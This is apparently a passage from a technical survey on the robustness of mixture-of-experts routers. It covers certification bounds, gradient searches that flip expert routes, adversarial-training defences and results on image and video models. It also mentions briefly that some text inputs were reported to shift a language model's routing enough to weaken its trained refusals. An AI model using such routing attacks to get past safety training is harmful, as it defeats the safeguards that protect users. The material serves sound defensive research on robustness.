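The layer in the last example responds continuously, so a tiny change in $p$ has a tiny effect on the hidden state. With an earlier mixture-of-experts layer, a tiny change can have a large effect. In the running example, if the outputs of experts 1 and 2 differ by 1 in some coordinate, the flip at (0.9, 0.9) moves the layer's output by 0.46 in that coordinate, however small the change that caused it. If the next router has the same matrix and receives the hidden state $h$, it tolerates a change of less than 0.1 per coordinate, so one possible flip upstream can leave its route undecided. Its own possible routes then add more jumps to the bounds for the layer after it.

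Attention carries the uncertainty to other tokens. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026), a paper on guarantees for compressed models, concludes that a certificate must fix the router, prove that the router's assignments are stable, or cover the changed routing. When the prompt changes, the same router weights can give a different route, so fixing the weights is not enough.

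The verifier proves stability layer by layer, starting from the first. If the bounds at a router satisfy all its inequalities, the verifier can pass them through the selected experts as it would through an ordinary network. The next router then gets a narrower range of hidden states than if several routes were possible. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 24 layers needs 2,400 such proofs, one for each token at each layer. For top-4 selection from 60 experts, checking the roughly 540,000 inequalities takes little compute, but all 2,400 routes must pass. If each route independently had a 1 per cent chance of lying too close to a tie, the chance of all passing would be about 3 in 100 billion.

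The real decisions are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. The experiment by Ma and colleagues also suggests that the problem is large, since changing only the program altered the route of most tokens in at least one layer. A verifier will therefore have to follow more than one route for most prompts.

A verifier could do so by splitting the set of possible inputs. Antal and colleagues do this for activation functions including the unit step, which jumps from one value to another at a threshold. Their exact method divides the set at the threshold and processes each side separately. They represent these sets as "stars", which can be cut exactly along a linear inequality. They do not consider routers, but the regions of a linear router also have linear boundaries, so a verifier could cut a star into one piece per possible route and pass each piece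 through that route's experts. With two possible routes at each of 30 decisions, there could again be about a billion combinations.

The alternative is to use one shape that covers all the possible outputs. If a coordinate is near 0 on one route and near 0.46 on the other, a convex shape must also include 0.23, which neither route may produce. The extra values make the next router's inequalities more likely to fail. With branch and bound, a verifier could use the single shape for flips that have little effect later and split on the rest, but it would have to find out which flips have little effect.

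### Networks whose selector has a certificate

Researchers have certified a component that selects between networks, although in image classifiers and not in language models. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined a large accurate network with a smaller one that a verifier could handle. A selector decides which of them classifies each image:

$$F(x) = s(x)\,F_{\text{small}}(x) + (1 - s(x))\,F_{\text{large}}(x), \qquad s(x) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

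This is top-1 routing between two experts. The selector can be a separate network that predicts which images will be easy to certify, or a rule that chooses the small network whenever that network's prediction is confident enough.

A certificate for the combined system needs two proofs over the same set of changed images, one that the selector always chooses the small network and one that the small network always gives the same answer. Without the proof about the selector, a slight change to the image could send it to the large network, which has no certificate. The code for this design, eth-sri's *ACE*, supports interval or zonotope bounds for the small network and selector. Its instructions recommend switching off certification of the large network, because it is usually "neither feasible nor successful".

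Müller and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbation set allowed every colour value to change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The system classified 90.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly and had certified robustness of 27.5 per cent. Earlier methods with similar robustness lost much more accuracy. Most images had no guarantee, so the high accuracy came largely from the uncertified part of the system.

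*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) attributes the limits of this approach on harder tasks to the poor scaling of deterministic methods. It keeps the design but certifies both parts by random sampling. The certificate holds only within the smaller of two radii, one for the selector and one for the small network. The same rule applies to a mixture-of-experts model, where a proof about the selected experts is useful only up to the distance at which the route may change.

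They tested this version on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The table below shows how the results change with the selector's threshold. Its two certified columns are for input changes with a total length of up to 1.0.

| Selector setting | Accuracy on unaltered images | Selector certified to choose the small network | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the large network | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
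| Small network for confident cases only | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Small network more often | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| Always the small network | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

In the second row, the selector sent 45.0 per cent of unaltered images to the small network, but its choice was certifiably stable for only 31.8 per cent. The small network could certify the right answer for most of those, so the selector was the main limit on the guarantee at this setting, even though it made only one choice between two networks.

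A language model's router is harder to certify because it makes a choice for every token at every layer, and developers do not usually train it to be certifiable. In these image classifiers, the selector also takes the image directly as input, so the verifier does not have to propagate bounds through earlier selections.

Since then, no one appears to have published a deterministic verification of a router in a mixture-of-experts language model, even a small one, although related work may exist under another name. *CertMoE* (2026), which certifies that routes in language models stay inside a pool, relies on sampling. Model size does not limit computing the exact distance at a single router in the same way. For Mistral Large 4, this would take 496 divisions per token per layer, but the resulting radius would apply to the hidden state at that router, not to the prompt.

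## Searching for inputs that change the route, and training against them

Bounds often cannot settle whether a small change to an image or a prompt can alter a route deep inside the model, but an auditor can search for such a change directly. An adversarial search starts from an ordinary input and tries changed versions from the perturbation set to find one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone with the model can confirm this by running the changed input under the same computing conditions. A failed search, like any passed test, does not prove that the property holds.

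Figures from a search therefore limit the truth on one side only. Suppose a search changes the route for 300 of 1,000 images. Then at least 30 per cent of the images have a flip within reach, and a better search might raise that figure to any level. Researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A weak search makes robust accuracy look too high. (Researchers also use searches to test certificates, since a single flip inside a certified set would expose an error.)

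### Aiming at the route, the answer or both

Most searches follow gradients. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that increases a chosen loss and moves the result back into the perturbation set if it has left. For images, the set usually allows each colour value to change by a few units on the 0–255 scale. An attack on the answer uses a loss that measures how wrong the prediction is, while an attack on the route uses one that measures how far the router's scores for the originally selected experts have fallen relative to the other experts' scores. A joint search adds the two losses.

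The running example shows why the target matters. Suppose expert 1 always outputs 0.2, expert 2 always outputs −2 and expert 3 always outputs 1, and the model answers "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. At $h = (1.0, 0.8)$ the route is {1, 3} and the sum, with weights rescaled to add up to one, is 0.58, so the model answers "yes".

A search aimed at the answer moves the hidden state in the direction that lowers this sum. On the current route, the sum falls only when weight shifts from expert 3 to expert 1, so the search moves the hidden state down and to the right, away from the boundary with expert 2. After a distance of 0.3, the sum is 0.46 and the answer is still "yes". A search aimed at the route moves the hidden state the other way, to close the gap between experts 1 and 2. It crosses the boundary after a distance of 0.141, where expert 2 replaces expert 1, the sum drops to −0.37,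 and the answer changes to "no".

The first search missed a wrong answer close to its starting point because the gradient describes only the smooth changes within a route, not the jump at its edge. The second search, however, can find flips that don't change the answer. If expert 2 had output 1 instead of −2, the search would have found the same flip, but the answer would have stayed "yes".

Gradient searches on real classifiers can fail just as badly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked a model with four experts and top-1 selection that classified 92.1 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps. Robust accuracy was 52.5 per cent when PGD targeted the whole model's answer but 3.1 per cent when it targeted only the experts, even though both sets of altered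 images were tested on the complete model, router included. The search that targeted the whole model therefore missed allowed changes that would have caused a wrong answer on about half of the images.

Zhang and colleagues note that top-1 selection can make gradient searches fail. When they replaced it with a smooth approximation during the search, the first figure fell to 46.0 per cent. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, lowered it to about 14 per cent. Both are still far above the 3 per cent that the search aimed at the experts had reached.

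### Separating the router's robustness from the experts'

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked which part of a mixture-of-experts model fails under attack. In their image classifiers, an expert is a group of channels in a convolutional layer, and each layer's router selects one expert per image. Most of their experiments used two experts per layer, each with half of the layer's channels. An image's pathway is the set of experts selected for it across all layers.

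The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training image and then adjusts the weights so that the model handles the changed image correctly. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the routers and experts together, the model was less robust than an ordinary network the size of a single pathway. They suggested that an attacker can succeed either by misleading a router or by fooling the experts it selects, so they trained the two separately.

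They first applied adversarial training to the routers alone, leaving all other weights as standard training had set them. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 37.6 per cent, a large gain, but still below the 47.7 per cent that an ordinary network the size of one pathway reached with adversarial training.

They then sorted the 10,000 attacked test images by whether any layer's selected expert had changed and whether the answer was wrong. They report that 76.3 per cent of the images kept their route in every layer and 31.7 per cent kept both their route and the right answer. The other shares below follow from these two figures and the robust accuracy.

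| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same expert in every layer | 31.7% | 44.5% |
| Different expert in at least one layer | 5.9% | 17.8% |

The route had not changed for about 71 per cent of the wrong answers, so a perfectly stable router would not have prevented them. A quarter of the images whose route did change still received the right answer.

The table does not measure how stable the routers were, because the search was aimed at changing the answer. When the experts are easy to fool, such a search can succeed without changing the route. A search aimed at changing the route would probably have done so for more than 23.7 per cent of the images.

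In the next stage, Chen and colleagues trained the experts against attacks while keeping the newly trained routers fixed. The model then answered correctly more often under attack, but a smaller share of images kept the same route. Since the routers' weights had not changed, their robustness had depended on the experts around them.

There are two plausible reasons. The router's inputs come from earlier layers, so new expert weights change those inputs, much as routes in a language model can change while the router's matrix stays frozen. Also, once the experts had become more robust, changing the route may have become an easier way for the search to cause a wrong answer. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Under either one, a developer who updates the experts after testing the router has to test the router again.

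### Training the two parts in turn

Chen and colleagues' remedy was to alternate between routers and experts, so that each part keeps adapting to the other. Write $\phi$ for the routers' weights and $\psi$ for all the others. The loss, which comes from an existing method called TRADES, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi, \phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell(x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big) \right].$$

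The first term penalises wrong answers on the unaltered image $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The second term looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that moves the model's prediction $f$ furthest, with the distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The method treats the routers as having to respond to whatever the experts currently are:

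$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathcal{L}(\psi, \phi^*(\psi)), \qquad \phi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(\psi, \phi).$$

Each iteration makes one update to the routers with the experts fixed, then one update to the experts with the routers fixed, because solving the second problem completely at every step would take far too long. Each update uses a different random batch of images and a new search. The procedure takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary adversarial training. Chen and colleagues could not prove that it converges, though it did in their experiments.

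The table gives robust accuracy against PGD. The permitted change was 8 steps for the two CIFAR collections and 2 for ImageNet.

| Images and network type | Full-width network without routers | Network of pathway size | Experts and routers trained together | Trained in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 48.1% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 51.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 55.7% |
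| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 22.7% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 41.2% | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, Wide-ResNet | 45.1% | 41.7% | 37.4% | 46.8% |

Alternating training beat joint training of the same model by 1.9 to 9.4 percentage points across all twelve combinations of images and network type tested. It also beat the full-width network in nine of the twelve, with less than half the computation per image.

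The advantage over the full-width network was much smaller under AutoAttack, a stronger search than PGD. On CIFAR-10, the Wide-ResNet version scored 45.9 per cent against the full-width network's 45.1, a lead of 0.8 points compared with 4.0 under PGD. Its lead over the same model trained jointly held up better, at 4.8 points.

Chen and colleagues also found that the method worked less well with ten experts per layer than with a few, which they attribute to the difficulty of protecting routers that have more pathways to choose from. Current language models choose from dozens or hundreds of experts, so these results may not apply to them.

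Training pushes a router towards choices that keep the prediction steady. The loss contains no term for the route, so switching between two experts that give the same prediction does not increase the loss. Keeping the route itself fixed would require adding a penalty for changes in the router's output.

A Japanese group has trained image models with such a penalty. Its 2024 poster, *摂動に対するスパース混合エキスパートモデルの頑健化*, introduces Pairwise Router Consistency, which trains the router to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. In a later article, *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2025), the method raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 75.8 to 76.3 per cent with top-2 selection. The article also shows how routes change as random noise increases. A router can keep its routes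 under random noise even if another small change to the input would alter them.

Zhang and colleagues tried instead to make flips less harmful. During ordinary adversarial training of their model, they saw sudden drops in accuracy, which they blame on the router sending attacked images to experts that had not learned to withstand attacks. They added a penalty on changes in the output of the second-ranked expert, the one most likely to take over. With the penalty, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 53.7 to 69.1 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for alternating training in the same set-up. Against AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 54.4 per cent with the penalty and 44.2 per cent with alternating training.

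### Newer tests on images and video

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) used larger experts, replacing whole convolutional layers or residual blocks (short groups of layers) in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with mixture-of-experts layers, usually with four experts each. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, the modified networks were more robust than the originals, and a single mixture-of-experts layer late in the network worked best. The new layers helped little or not at all with normal training.

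Pavlitska and colleagues compared two load-balancing losses. With one of them, the switch loss, the router sent most images to very few experts. The researchers then turned the router off and sent every image to one fixed expert, repeating this for each expert in turn. In three of the five models trained with the switch loss, some fixed experts withstood attacks better than the complete model did. Under attack, those experts kept about 25 per cent accuracy in the models with 4 and 16 experts and about 22 per cent in the model with 32, up to 7.5 points more than the original network without experts.

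Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts became robust because most of the adversarial training was concentrated on them, and that the router does not consistently use the most robust path. The second suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. An attacker gains nothing by changing the route when the router is turned off, so the attack on the fixed experts was a different search from the attack on the complete model. Pavlitska and colleagues did not report how often an attack changed the selected expert, which would have tested the explanation.

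*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two searches designed specifically for the router in video models. The models recognise human actions in short clips from the UCF-101 collection, using four experts and top-1 selection. The first search pushes each clip away from its original expert and towards the one the router ranked lowest, on the guess that this expert will handle the clip worst. The second, a joint search, also tries to make the final answer wrong. Both searches have full access to the model's weights and gradients.

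When colour values could change by up to 8 levels, a model with ordinary adversarial training answered 42.2 per cent of inputs correctly under a PGD attack on its router, and 18.1 per cent under the new search, which also targeted the router. An auditor who ran only PGD would have greatly underestimated how exploitable the router was.

In each pass through the training data, the matching defence first trains the router against attacks on the route, then trains the experts to which those attacks divert clips, and finally trains the whole model. The next table comes from a separate comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, again with changes of up to 8 steps.

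| Search | Right answers after ordinary adversarial training | Right answers after three-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 54.3% |
| PGD aimed at the answer | 19.2% | 36.4% |
| AutoAttack | 21.4% | 34.3% |
| New search aimed at the route | 18.2% | 51.9% |
| Joint search | 6.2% | 34.0% |

The joint search did by far the most damage to the ordinarily trained model, which supports the view that attacks on routers and experts reinforce each other. Against the three-stage model, it did barely more damage than AutoAttack. The defence may have removed the shared weakness, or the model may have learned to resist this family of searches in particular, since the three-stage training used searches from the same family. The AutoAttack result is some evidence against the second explanation because AutoAttack played no part in the training, but AutoAttack is not designed to look for flips.

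Wang, Liu and colleagues also report Lipschitz constants. The constant found by the search aimed at the route fell from 262 with ordinary training to 0.8 with three-stage training. The search measured the ratio of output change to input change only at the points it reached, so these values are lower bounds on the true constants. The fall is encouraging, but it does not certify any route, because a certificate needs an upper bound.

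All these experiments used images or video. In 2026, researchers reported that some text inputs can shift a language model's expert selection enough to weaken its trained refusals.

### What counts as a router failure

These works use the idea of a robust router for different things, and their figures are not comparable.

| Work | What it counts against the router | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
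| Chen and colleagues | A different expert in any layer, after a search aimed at the answer | Flips that only a search aimed at the route would find |
| Zhang and colleagues | A wrong answer after a search aimed at the router | Flips that leave the answer right |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Experts that receive almost no images, and fixed experts that beat the complete model | Whether an attack changes the selected expert |
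| Wang, Liu and colleagues | A wrong answer after a search aimed at the router, with plots of how routing shifts | The share of clips whose route changes |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more vulnerable than the router, because their model was still right about 55 per cent of the time after attacks on the router. But those attacks could have changed the router's choice for almost every image, if the new expert was often right too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) found that trained models' predictions stayed fairly stable even when the selected experts changed considerably.

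Counting wrong answers can also overstate the number of flips. The experts receive the altered image too, so a search aimed at the router may accidentally fool the original expert without changing the route. The video model's drop to 18 per cent therefore shows that attacks aimed at the router do great damage, but not how much of the damage came from changed routes.

Some of these works plot distributions that have a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues compared each image's pathway with one fixed reference pathway and plotted the overlap for unaltered and attacked images. If the two curves differ, some routes have changed, but many routes may have changed even if the curves coincide, because two different pathways can overlap equally with the reference.

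A stable route can be a bad sign, as the routing collapse in Pavlitska and colleagues' models shows. A router that sends every image to expert 4 satisfies exact stability over any perturbation set, but it leaves the other experts unused.

### Judging a claim of robustness

When a developer claims that a router withstands attacks, readers should first check whether any search targeted the router. A search for wrong answers can miss a nearby input that changes the route. In the video model with ordinary adversarial training, even AutoAttack missed many wrong answers that the joint search found.

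It also matters whether the search's designers knew how the defence worked. Access to the weights is not enough if top-k selection blocks the gradients, or if the defence was trained on the same attack used to test it. In a convincing test, someone who has the finished model and knows its training method designs a new search for its weak points.

Reported robust accuracies can be checked in two ways without access to the model. First, if several searches use the same perturbation set, the lowest robust accuracy among them is the best estimate, even if the searches had different targets. Zhang and colleagues apply this rule when they compare training methods. Second, robust accuracy should never rise when the perturbation set grows, because the larger set includes every change allowed in the smaller one. In the video experiments, an intermediate version of the defence scored 9.8 per cent against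 the joint search with changes of up to 8 steps and 10.1 per cent with changes of up to 10. The difference is small, but the search with the larger set must have missed some wrong answers that the other search found.

Finally, the developer should count route flips and wrong answers separately for the same inputs, as Chen and colleagues did. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. In its model, a network that uses only a few experts can be more robust to noise than a dense network as long as the router still selects the correct experts, but noise that causes misrouting can reverse this advantage. Because a single robust accuracy figure averages over both cases, a claim about the router needs the full two-by-two table of route flips and wrong answers for each size of perturbation set, using a search for inputs that change the route.

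## Judging whether a changed route changes the answer

Counting flips and wrong answers for the same inputs shows how often the two coincide, but not why one flip makes an answer wrong while another has no visible effect. Part of the reason is that flips change the layer's output by different amounts, depending on which two experts are swapped.

### How large the jump is at a flip

Suppose expert $j$ is about to replace expert $i$ on the route $S$, and write $E_i$ and $E_j$ for their outputs. At the tie the two logits are equal, so both experts would get the same weight, $s$. The normaliser, the total that the model divides by to make the weights add up to one, is also the same on both sides, because one term in it gives way to an equal one. The other selected experts therefore keep their weights, and their contributions cancel:

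$$\Big(s\,E_j + \sum_{e \in S \setminus \{i\}} s_e E_e\Big) - \Big(s\,E_i + \sum_{e \in S \setminus \{i\}} s_e E_e\Big) = s\,(E_j - E_i).$$

In the running example, experts 1 and 2 tie at (0.9, 0.9), where their logits are 1.8 and expert 3's is 1.98. The weight is

$$s = \frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8} + e^{1.98}} = 0.455,$$

so the output jumps by $0.455\,(E_2 - E_1)$. If expert 1 always outputs 0.2, expert 2 outputs −2 and expert 3 outputs 1, as in the earlier example of a search, the layer's output drops from 0.636 to −0.365. The smooth change on the way from (1.0, 0.8) to the tie was only 0.06.

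The expert that is about to leave has the lowest logit on the route, so its rescaled weight is at most $1/k$. With top-4 selection, the jump in the output is therefore at most a quarter of the difference between the two experts' outputs, while with top-1 selection it is the whole difference. The jump is smaller if the model doesn't rescale the weights (0.306 times the difference in the running example).

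The formula needs a correction for models in which a load-balancing bias is used to select experts but not to compute their weights. Two experts can then tie for the last place but have different weights, and the weights of the other selected experts also change when one replaces the other.

Jumps of the same size can have very different effects on the answer. A token with nearly all the probability may remain the most likely even after a large jump, but a small jump can reverse the order of two tokens whose probabilities are nearly equal. A jump can also cause more flips in later layers.

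### One term for the experts and one for the router

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) examines whether sparse models are more or less robust than dense ones. An earlier theorem by Bubeck and Sellke gave a reason to expect sparse models to be more robust. It shows that any function with $P$ parameters that memorises $N$ examples of $D$ numbers each has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of $\sqrt{ND/P}$. More parameters therefore allow a function whose output changes less when its input changes, and extra experts add parameters with little extra computation.

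Hard selection has jumps, so they analysed a smooth mixture in which every expert runs and softmax supplies the weights $p_i$. If $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of expert $i$ and $w_i$ its row in the router, the slope of the mixture satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \sum_i p_i L_i + \Big\| \sum_i p_i f_i(x)\,(w_i - \bar{w}) \Big\|, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_j p_j w_j.$$

The first term comes from the experts and would be there even if the weights never moved. The second comes from the router shifting weight between experts. With two experts the second term simplifies to

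$$p_1(1-p_1)\,|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,\|w_1 - w_2\|.$$

The router's contribution to the output's slope is zero when one expert has all the weight and largest, with a factor of 1/4, when two experts share the weight equally. If experts 1 and 2 of the running example make up the whole mixture, with constant outputs of 0.2 and −2, the slope at the tie is 0.25 × 2.2 × 2.83 = 1.56. Multiplying the router's matrix by ten would leave the boundary where it is but raise the slope to 15.6. As the multiplier grows, the mixture approaches hard top-1 selection, where the output changes by the full 2.2 at a single point. Both the slope under soft routing and the jump under hard routing are proportional to the difference between the experts' outputs at the boundary.

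For the first term, Puigcerver and colleagues considered linear experts with a fixed assignment of data to experts. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is the length of its weight vector. Suppose one group of examples varies only in the first coordinate and is fit by the weights (1, 0), while another varies only in the second and is fit by (0, 1). A dense model must use (1, 1) to fit both, which is 1.41 times as long as either expert's weight vector. If $E$ groups vary in orthogonal directions and their experts' weight vectors are equally long, each expert's constant is $1/\sqrt{E}$ times the dense model's, or a quarter of it for 16 experts.

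The advantage depends on how the data is divided. If the second group contains the negatives of the first group's inputs with the same targets, the best dense fit is zero everywhere, so its output doesn't change with the input, and each expert is more sensitive than the dense model. The theorem about linear experts also assumes a fixed assignment, so it doesn't cover inputs that switch experts.

### Attacks that changed many routes

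The experiments used hard selection. Puigcerver and colleagues compared a dense vision transformer with a sparse version in which every second feed-forward layer had 32 experts and top-2 selection. They trained both on a private Google collection of about 300 million images and then on ImageNet. The dense model misclassified 19.3 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images, and the sparse model misclassified 17.8 per cent. The sparse model also made fewer errors under PGD attacks over a wide range of attack sizes, both before and after the two models had adversarial training.

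The paper describes the two models as using equal computation, but its own figures are 12.4 billion operations per image for the sparse model and 8.9 billion for the dense one. A larger dense model, which uses 17.9 billion, roughly matched the sparse model's results.

The measure of flips is one minus the Jaccard similarity between a patch's two experts before and after the attack, averaged over patches. In an early layer it reached about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD, a stronger search that adjusts its own step size. Swapping one expert counts as 0.67 and swapping both counts as 1, so a value of 0.5 means that between 50 and 75 per cent of patches changed their route in that layer. AutoPGD changed far more routes than PGD but was only slightly better at causing wrong answers.

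The sparse model stayed ahead despite these flips, so Puigcerver and colleagues proposed that experts give similar outputs for inputs near the boundary between them. Away from the boundary their outputs must differ, since otherwise the sparse model would be no more accurate than the dense one. There was also evidence of redundancy in the models trained on ImageNet, where every model with more than two experts was about equally robust. On the large private collection, robustness improved as the number of experts rose to 16.

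The hypothesis fits the results, but so do other explanations. The experts may disagree at the boundary while later layers correct the error, or the route may change mainly for patches that hardly affect the classification. Beating a dense model doesn't prove that the flips were harmless either, since they may have lowered the sparse model's accuracy by less than its better experts raised it.

Two measurements would separate these explanations. The first is the disagreement itself. For a hidden state $h$ near a boundary, the nearest point where experts $i$ and $j$ tie is

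$$h_{\text{tie}} = h - \frac{g_i - g_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|^2}\,(w_i - w_j),$$

provided that the two are competing for the last place on the route there. Running both experts at this point gives the jump. If the hypothesis is right, the same two experts should differ much less at their ties than at hidden states far from any tie.

The second measurement is an intervention in which the researcher gives the model the attacked image but forces it to use the routes it chose for the original image. If accuracy hardly recovers, the flips did little harm. Puigcerver and colleagues ran neither test and based their inference only on accuracy and flip rates.

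### Swapping routes in a language model

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether routers choose well, but their data also show how much the choice matters. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for hard mathematics problems. For a given token, they replaced the route at the last mixture-of-experts layer with each of 32 alternatives, keeping everything else fixed. Each alternative had eight experts, drawn at random from the 32 highest-ranked experts with a preference for high scores. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the next token of the solution.

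| Average probability under the alternative routes | Share of tokens | Probability under the router's own route | Probability under the best of the 33 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or below | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The effect in the first row is small partly by construction, because the row includes only tokens for which the alternatives do well on average. The share of tokens in that row is more informative. For nearly four tokens in five, the model would almost certainly have written the same token with a different set of experts. The same share was 71.8 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, 67.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 52.5 per cent for OLMoE.

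In the last row, the best route raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. An answer of 1,000 tokens contains about 69 such tokens, and everything after each one builds on it. The increase was smaller for swaps in the first layer (11.4 points) and the middle layer (12.8). Yoon and colleagues also retrained only the last layer's router, leaving every expert unchanged, and this changed how many competition problems Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b solved.

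These swaps differ from the flips an auditor worries about. Many of them replace several experts at once, including some the router ranked well below the last selected expert. The table also reports the best alternative, whereas an auditor needs the worst. Each swap affects one token at one layer, while a changed prompt can change many routes together.

The earlier comparison of two programs by Ma and colleagues covers the opposite case, because rounding caused the flips and they probably occurred close to ties. Most tokens changed route in at least one layer, yet the two programs' predictions differed very little on average. Flips near ties therefore seem to be mild on average in that model, as expected under the hypothesis about agreement. But a few flips could be damaging without changing the average much, and training still collapsed without replay.

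### Training the expert that takes over

If experts don't agree well enough by themselves, training can push them to. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues added to adversarial training of their image classifiers does this indirectly. Their loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\, f_2(x)\big),$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ penalises wrong answers by the complete model and $f_2$ is the expert that the router ranks second for the attacked image. Nothing here asks $f_2$ to agree with the first-ranked expert. It only has to give the same output for the altered image as for the original. But each of these experts is a complete classifier for the same ten classes, so if both are accurate and steady, they will usually name the same class.

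On CIFAR-10, raising the weight $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 64.1 to 69.1 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.7 to 77.8 per cent. At 9, the model did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues explain that a penalty this strong makes an untrained expert keep its meaningless outputs.

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 50.9 to 56.8 per cent when PGD targeted the whole model. Against the search aimed at the experts, which did more damage, it raised accuracy from 42.1 to 46.3 per cent. The model without the penalty scored 83.8 per cent after attacks on its router, which looks wrong because it is well above the model's 70.8 per cent on unaltered images. Even a failed attack should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so little can be inferred about the router from this result.

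### Limiting the damage by mixing two models

Zhang and colleagues then combined a standard mixture-of-experts model $F_S$, which is accurate but fragile, with their robust one, $F_R$:

$$F_D(x) = (1-\alpha)\,F_S(x) + \alpha\,F_R(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The guarantee for such a combination comes from Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*. All outputs are probabilities, so the worst that the standard model can do is to give the right class 0 and a wrong class 1. This costs the right class $1-\alpha$ of its lead. The combined answer is therefore safe wherever the robust model's lead is at least

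$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ the required lead is 0.43. If the robust model gives the right class 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, its lead is 0.50, and no output of the standard model can change the answer. Route flips inside the standard model therefore need no analysis, however many there are and however large their jumps. It must still be proved that the robust model's lead survives every change in the perturbation set, and running the combination takes roughly as much compute as running two models.

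Joint training is meant to enlarge the robust model's lead. It alternates between training the robust model with the penalty and training both models for accuracy on unaltered images. The results below are for $\alpha = 0.7$. PGD and AutoAttack each targeted the combination, its robust half and its standard half, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of these six searches.

| Images and training | Unaltered | PGD on the combination | AutoAttack on the combination | Lowest of six searches |
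|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, halves trained separately | 89.8% | 67.8% | 33.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 92.3% | 74.6% | 54.6% | 45.6% |
| TinyImageNet, halves trained separately | 80.7% | 53.1% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| TinyImageNet, joint training | 84.9% | 57.4% | 52.9% | 28.8% |

Joint training improved every figure, and those on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin. But in all four rows, AutoAttack aimed at the standard half was the most damaging search. For many images, the robust half's lead was evidently too small to outweigh the standard half's output.

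### Which router the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues also state a certified radius for the robust model alone. Let $m_k$ be the lead of the right class over class $k$, $s_i$ the weight of expert $i$, and $L_i$ and $R_i$ the Lipschitz constants of that expert's score and of its weight. With $M_i \le 1$ as an upper limit on the expert's score, the radius is

$$\epsilon = \min_k \frac{m_k}{\sum_i (R_i M_i + s_i L_i)}.$$

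The theorem assumes that every $R_i$ is finite, but the experiments use hard top-1 selection, for which no finite $R_i$ exists across a boundary. In the running example, expert 2's weight rises from 0 to 0.455 at (0.9, 0.9). For two hidden states on opposite sides of the boundary, the ratio of the change in weight to the distance is 455 if they are 0.001 apart and 455,000 if they are 0.000001 apart. The logits do have a finite Lipschitz constant, so "the router is Lipschitz" may be true of the logits but false of the weights after selection. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives a similar case in which a router's parameter changes instead of its input. The scores change at a bounded rate, but with top-1 selection between experts that output 1 and −1, the output repeatedly jumps between the two.

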